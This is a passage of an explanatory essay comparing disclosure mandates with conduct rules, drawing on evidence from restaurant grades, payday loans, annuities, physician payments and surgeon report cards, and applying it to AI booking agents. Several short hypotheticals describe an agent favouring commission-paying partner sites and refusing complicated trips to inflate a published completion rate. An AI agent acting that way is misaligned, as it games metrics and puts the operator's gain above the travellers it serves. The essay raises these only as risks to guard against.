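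Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that the fall in illness probably had another cause. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added records of laboratory-confirmed infections. In the mid-1990s, southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused by contamination at a single large egg ranch. The outbreak was fading when Los Angeles introduced the grades. In 1998, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in Orange County, which introduced no grades, and by 20% in Los Angeles.

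Ho and colleagues then applied the original statistical model to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found about the same "effect" there. When they compared Los Angeles with those counties and corrected a flaw in the model, the effect disappeared.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion because illness in Los Angeles did fall relative to the rest of California. But they acknowledged that the fall was pronounced only when compared with the centre and north of the state, and was statistically insignificant when compared with the rest of the south. The outbreak was in the south, so the comparison with the rest of the south is more convincing. The 20% figure should no longer count as evidence that disclosure improves health.

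That does not prove the grades failed. Serious food poisoning is rare and comes in bursts, and Ho and colleagues say that better study designs lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial benefit. They also did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customer demand. The grades may well have changed how diners and restaurants behaved, but their effect on health is unknown.

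Other evidence suggests that diners do respond to hygiene scores when they see them while choosing a restaurant. In San Francisco, researchers worked with the review site Yelp to post the city's scores on restaurants' pages. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that intentions to buy fell by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to others. A prominent alert on the worst performers' pages reduced intentions to buy by a further 9%, even though it was based on the same inspections. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to receive another, so some of them apparently improved their hygiene.

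A grade is only as reliable as the inspection behind it. The Transparency Policy Project's overview of restaurant grading describes earlier research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. A letter grade for AI agents would also be unreliable if the graders were lenient or measured the wrong thing.

### A cost comparison on a payday lender's envelope

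The clearest success for disclosure comes from payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. The usual fee is $15 to $17 per $100 borrowed. Many customers cannot repay in full, so they pay the fee repeatedly to extend the loan. American lenders already had to disclose the annual percentage rate (APR), which is often above 400%. In a small telephone survey, about half of the borrowers said they did not know the rate, and many of the others gave a figure close to 15%, apparently mistaking the fee for the APR.

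Bertrand and Morse (2010), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, ran an experiment at 77 stores of a national payday lending chain in 2008. Staff handed customers their loan in cash in an envelope, and the researchers randomly varied by store and day what was printed on it. A control group received the chain's ordinary envelope. The researchers used the lender's records to follow 1,441 borrowers for about four months.

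| Information on the envelope | Fall in average borrowing per pay period |
|---|---|
| Fees in dollars for a $300 loan over time, reaching $270 after three months, against $15 on a credit card | $55 (23%) |
| An APR of 443%, against 16% on a credit card and 18% on a car loan | $38 (16%) |
| How many times borrowers typically renew a loan before repaying it | $28 (12%) |

The envelope with the dollar comparison also lowered the chance that people borrowed at all in a given pay period by about 6 percentage points, an 11% reduction from the control group's 54%. Its effect was the most consistent of the three envelopes, but the differences between them were too small to establish firmly that it was better. Some customers also received a savings planner, which had no effect on borrowing.

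Only about a fifth of the customers staff approached agreed to take part. The records covered a single lender, so they may have missed loans from others, although the dollar comparison seemed to work as well in areas with few or no competing stores. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) raised the more serious objection that the experiment held the lender's behaviour constant. A lender required to hand out such an envelope for years could change its fees, sales pitch or the look of its paperwork.

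In 2012 Texas began requiring payday lenders to give customers a plain comparison of costs modelled on Bertrand and Morse's work. Austin and Dallas separately limited the size of loans relative to income and required borrowers to repay in instalments. The state's notice reduced borrowing by 13%, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary *Disclosing Costs and Setting Loan Limits Reduce Payday Borrowing* (2021). That is close to the experimental result, even though lenders in the market were free to respond. *The effects of disclosure and enforcement on payday lending in Texas* (Wang and Burke, 2022) found that the cities' rules cut lending by 61% in Austin and 44% in Dallas, mostly after enforcement began.

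Texas comes closer than the CARD Act to a direct comparison because the notice and the limits applied to the same loans. The limits reduced lending much more, but they are not necessarily better. A borrower who turns down a loan after reading the notice has decided that it costs too much. Limits also stop people who understood the cost and needed the money anyway, and some of them may have gone to lenders outside the city.

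### What the effective notices had in common

Plain wording and specific numbers do not explain the results by themselves, since the 36-month notice gave each customer an exact dollar amount and barely changed repayments. The payday envelope and the Yelp alert reached people during the transaction or while they were choosing, without requiring a search. They gave a comparison or a warning that people could understand at once and easily act on, by borrowing less next time or eating somewhere else. The envelope also corrected a mistake that many borrowers were making about the cost. In contrast, a cardholder who read the repayment notice had to find extra money every month for three years to act on it, and a shopper who opened a software licence faced pages of terms with no obvious way to use them.

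This explanation is partly guesswork, because the studies involved different products and people. The Yelp alert is the best evidence that presentation matters, since it drew on inspections that were already public. The payday envelopes are weaker evidence, because even the less effective versions seem to have reduced borrowing somewhat.

For the hotel booking, a notice with these features would appear before payment and say something like "The same room costs $25 less on another site. We earn $20 if you book here." A traveller could act on that in seconds. The company has an incentive to write "we may receive commissions from partners" instead, and to put it in a linked document. Bertrand and Morse wrote the text on the payday loan envelopes, and the lender only handed them out. A mandate that lets the seller choose the wording and placement is unlikely to produce a notice as effective.

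## Securities law: informing investors and binding brokers

American companies that sell shares to the public have little say in the content and format of their disclosures, unlike a booking company that words its own notice about commissions. The Securities Act of 1933 requires companies to disclose information when they offer new securities. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires listed companies to keep reporting afterwards, and it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce both laws. A company may still sell a poor investment as long as it describes the investment truthfully. Supporters of disclosure usually treat this system as their best example.

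### Why investors need not read the filings

Companies file their reports in standard formats, so readers can compare companies with each other or track one company over several years. Outside auditors check the accounts. Investors can sue over false statements, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges over deliberate ones. The disclosure system therefore includes a conduct rule, the ban on fraud, and the disclosures would be far less useful without it.

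Share prices also move when only a few people have read a disclosure. Suppose a report reveals a debt that makes a company's shares worth $40 instead of $50. Professional investors sell until the price falls to about $40, and someone who buys the next day pays that price without having read the report. Hotel bookings are different because a few careful travellers who book elsewhere do not lower the price for everyone else.

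This protection is weaker for small companies, because few analysts follow them. An accurate share price also doesn't help workers or customers if investors don't care how the company treats them. The system took decades to build. Graham recounts that Felix Frankfurter, who advised President Franklin Roosevelt, called the reporting requirement "a modest first installment". Accountants later took the lead in proposing international accounting standards, which 168 countries have adopted.

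### Did the early laws help investors?

Economists have argued about whether the Securities Act of 1933 helped investors since 1964, when George Stigler compared new share issues from the 1920s with issues from after the Second World War. If the law had kept bad investments off the market, buyers of new shares should have done better than before, relative to the market as a whole. Stigler found little improvement over the five years after each issue. Returns varied less under the law, but that could be because it kept out frauds or because it kept out risky but honest newcomers. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman disputed Stigler's data and conclusions the same year.

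In 1973 George Benston tested whether the 1934 law's disclosure requirement had helped investors. Many companies listed in New York already published their sales figures, and the law made the others start. If investors had needed those figures, the share prices of the two groups should have behaved differently once publication became compulsory. Benston found no measurable difference. But even the companies that had not published sales figures generally published balance sheets and profits, so the law gave investors only a little more information about them. The test also could not count any frauds the law deterred.

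A later extension of the law allowed a cleaner comparison. Until 1964, the 1934 reporting requirements did not cover companies whose shares traded over the counter, meaning through dealers instead of on an exchange. Congress then extended the requirements to the large ones. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, used listed companies, which already had to report, as a comparison group. They measured abnormal returns:

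abnormal return = actual return − return expected from comparable shares

In the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply, the most affected companies had abnormal returns of roughly 3.5%, meaning that their shares returned about 3.5 percentage points more than comparable shares. Estimates for the whole period from the law's proposal until it took effect range from 11.5% to 22.1%. Investors evidently expected these companies to be worth more to them under the new rules, perhaps because managers who publish accounts find it harder to enrich themselves.

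Some of the shareholders' gain may have come at the expense of insiders at the same companies, and Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much. The larger estimates are also less reliable than the 3.5%, because more unrelated news can affect a share price over many months than over a few weeks. Still, this evidence is better than that in either of the older studies. It does not necessarily contradict Benston, since a mandate should matter more for companies that have been disclosing less.

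### Mine-safety records in a second place

Share prices measure what owners gain and are a poor guide to how a company treats anyone else. American mines offer a test of this. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, a federal regulator, was already publishing each mine's injuries and safety citations on its website when the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed companies that own mines to repeat this information in their annual and quarterly reports. These companies also had to file a separate report with the SEC after every "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach.

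*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by companies that file with the SEC with mines owned by other companies. The mandated reporting reduced citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%, according to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where most of the researchers worked. Productivity fell by 0.9% relative to the other mines, which would be consistent with people working more carefully.

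The filings repeated public information, but they reached people who could put pressure on the companies. When a company reported an imminent danger order to the SEC, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the safety regulator's website. Share prices also typically fell 1.4 percentage points more after a safety report. Socially responsible funds reacted especially strongly.

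Mine operators report their own injuries, so under-reporting could explain some of the 13% drop. It is less likely to explain all of it, because citations, which government inspectors write, also fell. The mandate also depended on conduct rules, since inspectors can cite a mine only for breaking a safety requirement. The study therefore measures what publicity added to existing binding rules, and does not establish what publicity would have achieved without them.

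### Publishing executives' pay

Before the 1930s, American companies almost never revealed what they paid their executives. Then lawsuits exposed payments of $1.6 million to the president of Bethlehem Steel and almost $2 million to the head of American Tobacco. Some politicians wanted to limit executive pay. Congress rejected a proposal to deny government loans to companies that paid their chief executives more than $15,000, but a federal official pressed railway companies into a $60,000 limit. Roosevelt preferred disclosure, which was easier to defend in court and which supporters expected to embarrass companies into paying less.

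Researchers usually can't compare pay before and after disclosure because the earlier figures were secret. Mas (2016), in *Does Disclosure affect CEO Pay Setting?*, could do so because the Federal Trade Commission released pay records in February 1934 that it had collected for 1928 to 1932. Mas linked these to records from 1934 to 1940 for more than 350 companies and compared chief executives' pay with the incomes of other high earners.

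Average pay did not fall between 1932 and 1934, and if anything it rose relative to the incomes of other high earners. Chief executives whose pay had been low for the size and industry of their company caught up, while most highly paid executives kept what they had. Pay fell steeply only for the top 2% or so, with a drop of about 80% at the very top. Mas suggests that companies used the new figures as a benchmark. An underpaid executive could now point to better-paid rivals, and public anger seems to have restrained only the most conspicuous salaries.

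The Depression makes it hard to be sure of the cause. The top marginal tax rate also rose, from 25% in 1931 to 63% in 1932. Mas argues that taxes do not easily explain why pay moved towards the norm for each company size and industry, and found no similar narrowing in hourly workers' earnings. But the study had no comparison group of similar executives whose pay stayed secret, so its conclusion is only suggestive.

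Evidence from the 1990s differs. The SEC moved company filings online in stages between 1993 and 1996, and *Does Enhanced Disclosure Curb CEO Pay?*, by Babenko, Bennett and Wang, uses that staggered timing in a difference-in-differences design, which is stronger than the design available for 1934. Press coverage of pay increased, and total pay fell by 7% to 10%. The highest-paid executives had the largest cuts, mainly in pay linked to shares, which also weakened their financial incentives. The pay figures were already public before the filings went online, so, as with mines, companies changed what they did when public information became easier to find.

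In 2018, companies began publishing the ratio of the chief executive's pay to the median employee's, and this disclosure also did not reduce pay. Biddle (2022) describes University at Buffalo research that found average total pay stayed the same. Companies reduced components that might attract bad headlines, such as share awards and perks, and made up the difference with other kinds of pay.

Publicity seems to work best on pay that journalists are likely to write about. It can also inform competitors. If travel companies had to publish their commissions, one that earned $20 a booking might discover that a rival earned $30 and ask its partner sites for more.

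### Annuities and the brokers who sell them

Securities regulators also restrict conduct directly, such as through controls on automated trading. The closest parallel to the $450 booking is a rule about retirement advice. A variable annuity is a retirement product in which an insurer invests a customer's savings in funds and later pays them out, often as regular income. Customers buy it through a broker. The insurer pays the broker a commission of anywhere from nothing to more than 10% of the amount invested, and the customer pays the insurer yearly expenses.

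Insurers already had to disclose their maximum commissions in each product's prospectus. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2020) collected these figures by hand and matched them to quarterly sales of 2,099 products. Sales were about 6.4% higher when commissions were one percentage point higher, and about 15% higher when expenses were one percentage point lower. Comparing the two effects is misleading because the broker receives the commission once, while the investor pays the expenses every year.

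To put the two on the same footing, Egan and colleagues assumed that people keep an annuity for 20 years and discounted future costs by 5% a year. On those assumptions, one point of yearly expenses costs the investor 12.46% of the original investment in today's money. The comparison then becomes:

- Saving the investor 1% of the investment: 15% ÷ 12.46 ≈ 1.2% more sales
- Paying the broker 1% of the investment: 6.4% more sales

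Sales were therefore about five times as sensitive to the broker's gain as to the investor's. The ratio is roughly four in later versions of the study. It falls to just under two if people hold the annuity for only ten years and discount future costs by 20% a year, so the finding that sales respond more to the broker's gain is more certain than any particular ratio.

To test whether the products with high commissions were better in ways the data did not capture, the researchers compared versions of the same annuity and found a similar pattern. In late 2012, for instance, Prudential sold two versions of one product with the same 59 investment options. One paid brokers 5.5% and the other paid 2%, and the higher-paying version took 93% of the sales. It cost customers 0.05 percentage points less a year but locked up their money for four years.

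### A duty that changed sales before it took effect

In February 2015 President Barack Obama announced a plan to make brokers who advise on retirement savings act as fiduciaries, who owe their clients a duty of loyalty. The Department of Labor published a proposal that April and issued the final rule in April 2016. Brokers could still receive commissions if, among other conditions, their firm accepted the fiduciary duty in a contract, charged no more than reasonable compensation, and disclosed its conflicts of interest. The regulation therefore combined a conduct rule with a transparency mandate, and the contract let clients sue.

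Sales changed while the rule was still a proposal:

| Variable annuities | Change in quarterly sales, early 2015 to early 2016 |
|---|---|
| Most expensive quarter of products | −52% |
| Least expensive quarter of products | −9% |
| All products | −19% (from $32 billion to $26 billion) |

Firms prepared for the rule even as they lobbied against it. In a Deloitte survey published in March 2016, 78% of brokerages and similar firms had begun to plan or make changes. Insurers also adapted. Products launched from 2016 onwards had yearly expenses 0.35 percentage points lower than those launched in the three years before.

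An extra percentage point of expenses was associated with 16% lower sales before 2016 and 47% lower sales afterwards. But among products with similar expenses and features, Egan and colleagues found no change in how strongly sales responded to commissions. Brokers apparently became less willing to sell expensive annuities, but still favoured the ones that paid them more when the cost to the client was similar. If a booking company owed a duty of loyalty, its agent might likewise avoid the $450 room but still choose a partner site whenever the prices matched.

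### Other causes and other products

The annuity industry rejected these conclusions. In InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* (2020), Jason Berkowitz of the Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, pointed to other causes of falling sales, including the coronavirus pandemic. The pandemic cannot explain a fall that had happened by early 2016. A better objection is that the rule covered cheap annuities as well as expensive ones, so the cheap ones are not an unregulated comparison group. If brokers moved clients from expensive products to cheap ones, the 43-point gap between them exaggerates the effect on each. Another event that hurt only expensive annuities in 2015 could also have widened the gap.

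Some states already imposed fiduciary duties on brokers under common law, so comparing states offers a separate check. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, found that these duties raised investors' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year and reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%. The drop in entry could mean that higher costs drove out useful advisers, or that bad advice had become less profitable.

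Many customers instead bought fixed indexed annuities, whose returns depend on a market index and include a guaranteed minimum. Their share of the combined market for variable and fixed indexed annuities grew from 27% in early 2015 to 47% in early 2019. Total quarterly sales of the two types fell by only 5% in the year to early 2016. Indexed annuities still pay brokers commissions, but the average in 2016 was 5.5%, compared with 6.4% for variable annuities.

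Egan and colleagues count this switch as a benefit. They estimate that buyers' risk-adjusted returns rose by up to 0.92 percentage points a year, but lower expenses account for only about a quarter of that. The rest comes from a model of investors' preferences for products and features, estimated from what people bought through brokers. The fall in average expenses, about 0.2 points a year, is the more dependable figure.

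### Lost advice and the end of the rule

Opponents of the rule also warned that people with small accounts would lose access to advice. The Fifth Circuit took this warning seriously when it struck the rule down in March 2018, in *Chamber of Commerce of the USA v. United States Department of Labor*. It noted that MetLife, AIG and Merrill Lynch had withdrawn from parts of the market. Small investors often preferred commissions because they traded rarely, and a yearly management fee could cost them more. In a 2017 Deloitte survey, 19% of brokerage firms had limited or stopped advice on moving retirement savings between accounts.

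Egan and colleagues found no sign that annuities open to small investors lost more sales than those with high minimum purchases. That evidence is indirect, because they could not see individual customers' wealth or count people who had lost advice on other investments. They also calculated how badly the 5% who stopped buying annuities would have had to fare to cancel out the gains of the other 95%:

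0.95 × 0.92 ÷ 0.05 ≈ 17 percentage points a year

Almost no alternative investment would be that much worse. But if we count only the 0.2-point saving in expenses, the break-even loss is about 4 points a year. Someone who kept their savings in cash while the stock market rose could easily lose that much.

The court overturned the rule because it thought the department had exceeded its powers. In its view, Congress had used "fiduciary" in the traditional sense of someone in a special relationship of trust and confidence, and not every broker making a single sale fit that description. Even so, variable annuity sales had not recovered by 2019, and many insurers kept the changes they had made, perhaps because they expected other regulators to step in. The SEC adopted its own standard for brokers, Regulation Best Interest, in 2019, and all 50 states now have best-interest standards for annuity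 sales.

The Department of Labor tried again in 2024 with a rule covering one-off advice about retirement accounts. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order and Final Judgment* (2026) vacated the rule in March 2026, after the department chose not to oppose the insurers' request. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026) reports that the department then restored its narrower 1975 test and said it would not write a replacement rule. A legislature that wanted a similar duty for booking agents could reduce this risk by writing the duty into a statute, rather than relying on a regulator to derive it from a decades-old law.

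## Medicine: publishing payments, results and trials

Doctors, like annuity brokers, can receive money from the companies whose products they recommend. In the United States, a drug company's sales representative may visit a practice every two weeks, bring lunch for the staff and offer some of the doctors consulting work. A doctor may then prescribe an expensive brand-name drug when a cheap generic would work as well.

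State and federal "sunshine laws" require companies to report these payments for publication, but doctors remain free to accept them. Some academic medical centres (university-affiliated hospitals and clinics) instead restricted what the representatives could do. Ian Larkin of the University of California, Los Angeles, helped study both approaches in the same five states, so they can be roughly compared.

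### Massachusetts publishes doctors' names

From July 2009 Massachusetts required companies to report each payment of $50 or more with the doctor's name, and in November 2010 the state put the first records online. Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, compared 48 months of prescriptions by 5,730 doctors in Massachusetts and four other states. After the law took effect, Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer brand-name drugs relative to doctors in the other states. An earlier draft, *Regulating Conflicts of Interest through Public Disclosure and Social Image Incentives*, estimated the fall at about 4%, or 135,000 prescriptions over two years, and found no significant change in generics.

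Patients looking up their doctors cannot explain much of the fall in prescribing, because it happened before there was a database to search and among doctors who never appeared in it. In the draft, only 413 of the 2,719 Massachusetts doctors had accepted a reported meal between 2009 and 2012, and 345 had accepted a consulting payment.

Chao and Larkin think that doctors, anticipating disclosure, turned down lunches and fees to avoid appearing biased, and then had less reason to favour the drugs that the representatives promoted. Most of the doctors were paid salaries that did not depend on how many patients they saw, so they were probably protecting their reputations more than their incomes. But the state had no records of payments from before the law, so the researchers could not observe any doctor giving them up.

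### A ban inside the disclosure law

The Massachusetts law also contained conduct rules. It prohibited some gifts and, according to American Medical News (2013), most company-paid meals until July 2012. Chao and Larkin's data end in mid-2011, so the meal ban was in force throughout the period in which they measured the law's effect.

The evidence against patient choice as a cause does not rule out the ban. A doctor who lost a regular company dinner in July 2009 might never have appeared in the payment records and might have immediately started prescribing less of the company's drug, even without caring about publicity.

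The ban probably explains only part of the fall. According to Chao and Larkin's draft, companies could still provide meals in offices and hospitals, and these meals and practice-related gifts made up most of what they gave doctors. Food also remained the most common payment in the state's records. But the study cannot separate the effect of publishing payments from the effect of limiting them. Some academic medical centres in the same five states were also restricting sales visits during these years, which could have distorted the comparison in either direction.

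Chen, Levonyan and colleagues (2019), in *Mandatory Disclosure*, came closer to isolating the effect of publicity. They used payment records from 2009 to 2011, covering every state, that 12 drug companies had released, mostly because of legal settlements. The number of payments in Massachusetts fell after the state put its own records online, even though its gift rules had already applied for over a year. In states where companies reported only to officials, payments looked the same as in states with no law. Companies had to do paperwork whether or not the state published their reports, so doctors apparently cared about who could see the payments.

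In the states that published companies' payments to doctors, payments shrank among doctors who accepted less than $100 and grew among those who accepted more. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors want more money if they risk embarrassment, and that companies will pay it only to the doctors who increase sales most. If booking companies responded similarly, they might drop their small commissions and keep the large ones. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* reports a different pattern among orthopaedic surgeons, who received more payments, mostly food and drink, after national disclosure began, while the median value fell.

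### The national law and cholesterol drugs

The federal Physician Payments Sunshine Act is a cleaner test because it requires companies to report payments but does not limit the payments themselves. Congress passed it in 2010, companies began collecting the data in August 2013, and the government published the first records on the Open Payments website in September 2014.

In *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol, from 549 doctors in New York, Rhode Island and New Hampshire with those from 700 doctors across the border in Massachusetts and Vermont, which already had disclosure laws. New prescriptions for brand-name statins fell by about 2% after the government proposed its detailed rules and by 7% once companies started recording payments. The 7% is close to the 6.4% that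 Li and colleagues cite from the published Massachusetts study. Most of the fall again came before the payments were published, and prescribing changed little once patients could look up payments to their doctors.

The absolute change was small. Doctors newly covered by disclosure wrote an average of 0.4 new brand-name statin prescriptions a month for patients of the three insurers in the data, so a 7% cut means about one fewer prescription per doctor every three years. The comparison group is also imperfect. Massachusetts relaxed its meal ban in July 2012, in the middle of the study. If that led doctors there to prescribe more brand-name drugs, the effect of the Sunshine Act would look larger than it was.

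Patients did not clearly benefit either. Doctors prescribed fewer brand-name statins but no more generic ones, so some people may have gone without a drug they needed. Li and colleagues found almost no change in the average health of the remaining statin patients, who would have been sicker on average if doctors had stopped prescribing statins only to healthier people.

Congress later extended the law to nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 2021. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them with physicians nationwide and found that the generic share of their prescriptions rose 0.23 percentage points more than physicians' did, which the researchers consider too little to matter clinically. Generics already made up about 85% of these clinicians' prescriptions, and companies paid them much less than they paid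 physicians, so disclosure had less to change.

### What patients learned

*Effect of the public disclosure of industry payments information on patients* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 2,180 adults in September 2014, around the time Open Payments went online, and again two years later. It used residents of three states that had already published payments as the comparison group. After two years, only about 3% of respondents knew whether their own doctor had received money, and disclosure had not measurably increased that share. An earlier survey found that 1.5% of people had used the database, although about 65% of patients see a doctor who received a payment in the previous year.

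The share of people who knew the information was public rose by an estimated 9.6 percentage points relative to the comparison states, but most of that gain came from a decline in awareness in those states. In the states where disclosure was new, the share rose by only 3.2 points.

Disclosure may also have slightly reduced trust in doctors who took no money. In *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (2019), the same team followed 1,388 people who had kept the same doctor. Trust in that doctor fell by 0.56 points on a scale from 5 to 25, even after accounting for whether patients knew about any payments. News reports about large payments may have made people warier of doctors in general. Only 144 people lived in the comparison states, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

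### Which doctors changed

Li and colleagues found that almost all of the fall came from the third of doctors with the highest drug spending before the law, who cut new brand-name statin prescriptions by 15%. In their published study, Chao and Larkin also attribute the fall in Massachusetts to doctors who had prescribed brand-name drugs heavily. Yet UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* reported on the Massachusetts study under a headline that called high-prescribing physicians "unaffected".

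The headline confuses sorting doctors by payments with sorting them by how much they prescribed. Among Massachusetts doctors who accepted meals or consulting fees, those who did not change were the quarter with the highest payments after the law took effect. They also prescribed more than average, but the researchers did not select them on that basis.

Suppose two doctors prescribed equally large amounts of brand-name drugs before the law. One then gives up company lunches and prescribes less, while the other changes nothing. Sorting doctors by their earlier prescribing puts both in the top group, and its average falls. Sorting by later payments puts only the second doctor in the top group, and its average stays the same. The findings are therefore compatible, but the result for the highest-paid doctors is partly circular, because doctors who gave up payments could not be in that group.

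The heavy prescribers in the statin study continued to receive the most money after the law, averaging $3,730 each, compared with $1,502 for the others. Li and colleagues had no earlier payment records, so they could not tell whether these doctors had started accepting less or had become more careful about what they prescribed. Chao and Larkin concluded that eliminating the conflicts might require bans.

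### Limits on sales visits

Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, studied conduct rules at 19 academic medical centres that restricted drug companies' sales visits to doctors between 2006 and 2012. They compared 2,126 doctors at these centres with 24,593 similar doctors not subject to such restrictions. After the restrictions, the average promoted drug's share of prescriptions in its class fell by 1.67 percentage points from 19.3%, a relative fall of 8.7%. The average share for drugs not promoted through sales visits rose by 0.84 points.

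Representatives could still visit every centre, so doctors could still hear about new drugs, which companies give as the main reason for the visits. The most common restriction was a ban on meals and other small gifts, according to *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior* (Rea, 2017). The Massachusetts study also undermines the claim that meals matter mainly because they come with information. If that were true, the law should have reduced prescriptions of new drugs most, but in the draft it mainly affected older ones.

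I.M. Matters' *Restrictions on drug detailing may lead to less prescribing* (2017) reports the researchers' estimate that a fall of one percentage point in market share could cost the average promoted drug about 5% of its revenue. Prescribing changed significantly for six of the eight classes of drugs, but not for diabetes drugs or antipsychotics.

The restrictions had a statistically significant effect at only nine of the 19 centres, and the design of the rules seems to have mattered:

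| Rules at the centre | Centres | Centres with a significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on gifts, limits on access, and explicit enforcement | 11 | 8 |
| One or more of these missing | 8 | 1 |

A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, but centres that adopted all three rules may also have been more determined to cut drug costs. Some centres may have had too few doctors for the researchers to detect a real effect. 2 Minute Medicine's *Academic medical center detailing policies impact physician prescribing* points out that the comparison doctors worked mostly in private practice, so their prescribing might have changed differently even without the rules.

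The restrictions look only slightly more effective than publication, with a relative fall of 8.7% against 6% or 7%. The measures differ, since Larkin and colleagues counted shares of prescriptions and the disclosure studies counted prescriptions. Shares add up to 100%, so the gain for unpromoted drugs does not prove that doctors wrote more prescriptions for them. Still, the difference is far smaller than the 200-fold gap between fee limits and repayment notices on credit cards. This may be because doctors care what colleagues and patients think of them and can easily refuse a lunch.

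More direct comparisons favour limits. *From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025) cites research by King and Bearman in which state gift bans slowed the spread of new drugs more than disclosure alone did. Of the four state disclosure laws that Cheng and colleagues compared, only Massachusetts's appeared to reduce payments, with travel payments 44% lower. They credit its detailed reporting, public database and fines, but it was also the law that restricted gifts and meals and made companies audit their own compliance.

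### Report cards for heart surgeons

Report cards publish what happened to patients, which seems more useful to someone choosing a doctor than a list of lunches. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery. To avoid penalising surgeons who took on sicker patients, New York adjusted the rates roughly as follows:

adjusted death rate = (actual deaths ÷ predicted deaths) × state average

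The prediction uses recorded facts such as age and other illnesses, but a surgeon may notice frailty that the records miss. Suppose a surgeon's usual 100 patients have two predicted deaths and two actual ones. The surgeon then accepts ten frail patients, each with a predicted risk of 10% but a real risk of 20%. Predicted deaths rise to three and actual deaths to about four, so the surgeon now looks a third worse than average and would have scored better by refusing those patients.

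Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this happened by comparing elderly Medicare patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. They studied everyone admitted with a heart attack as well as those who had surgery, because surgeons' choice of patients could affect only the makeup of the surgery group. After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, relative to those elsewhere. Patients also went to more suitable hospitals. But treatment cost more and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run.

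Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, found a more encouraging response to report cards among surgeons in Pennsylvania. The report cards showed surgeons how they compared with their peers, which many had not known, and this could motivate them even if it did not affect how many patients they attracted. Kolstad estimated that surgeons responded about four times as strongly to this new information as to the prospect of gaining or losing business.

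These findings can both be right. Kolstad studied the quality of surgeons' work on the patients they accepted, while Dranove and colleagues included people who never had surgery. A surgeon could improve out of professional pride and still turn away someone whose death would worsen the surgeon's published results. Professional pride is also a poor model for a booking agent, because the company that configures the agent decides how to respond to a published score. The company could raise a published completion rate by making the agent refuse complicated trips.

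### Trial results that go unreported

Sponsors of drug trials can similarly make a drug look better by leaving out bad results. If trials that find no benefit go unpublished, doctors who read only the published ones will overestimate the drug. A registry makes omissions visible because researchers describe a trial, including what they will measure, before they know the results.

Trial registration became common after leading medical journals required it, with a penalty that researchers cared about. In 2005 their editors began refusing to publish unregistered trials, and the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October.

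Registration may also have led researchers to report their findings more honestly. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to declare that outcome in advance, only two of 25 did. Other changes over the same years, such as better standard treatment for comparison patients, could explain part of the drop.

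Sponsors have been much slower to report results, though a 2007 federal law requires many of them to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completing the trial. The law lets the FDA seek fines of more than $10,000 a day. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them, and for 64% counting late reports. Drug companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, perhaps because they have staff to handle regulatory deadlines.

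The FDA had not fined anyone when DeVito and colleagues wrote, and it sent its first formal notice of noncompliance only in April 2021. Government-funded research did little better. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) with results due in 2019 or 2020. Researchers had reported results on time for 35, late for 12 and not at all for 25. The NIH could have withheld new grants from researchers who failed to report, much as the journals withheld publication, but it kept funding them.

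## Who acted: agents that must identify themselves

Sunshine laws put a doctor's name next to each payment, but an AI agent can book a room or email a hotel without any sign that it is software or whose software it is. The EU has had a partial remedy since August 2, 2026, when Article 50(1) of the AI Act began to apply.

### The European duty

Under Article 50(1), developers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are interacting with AI. A travel company that has an agent built and offers it under its own name counts as a developer. The duty covers only systems that can hold a genuine two-way exchange with a person, with nobody relaying the system's messages.

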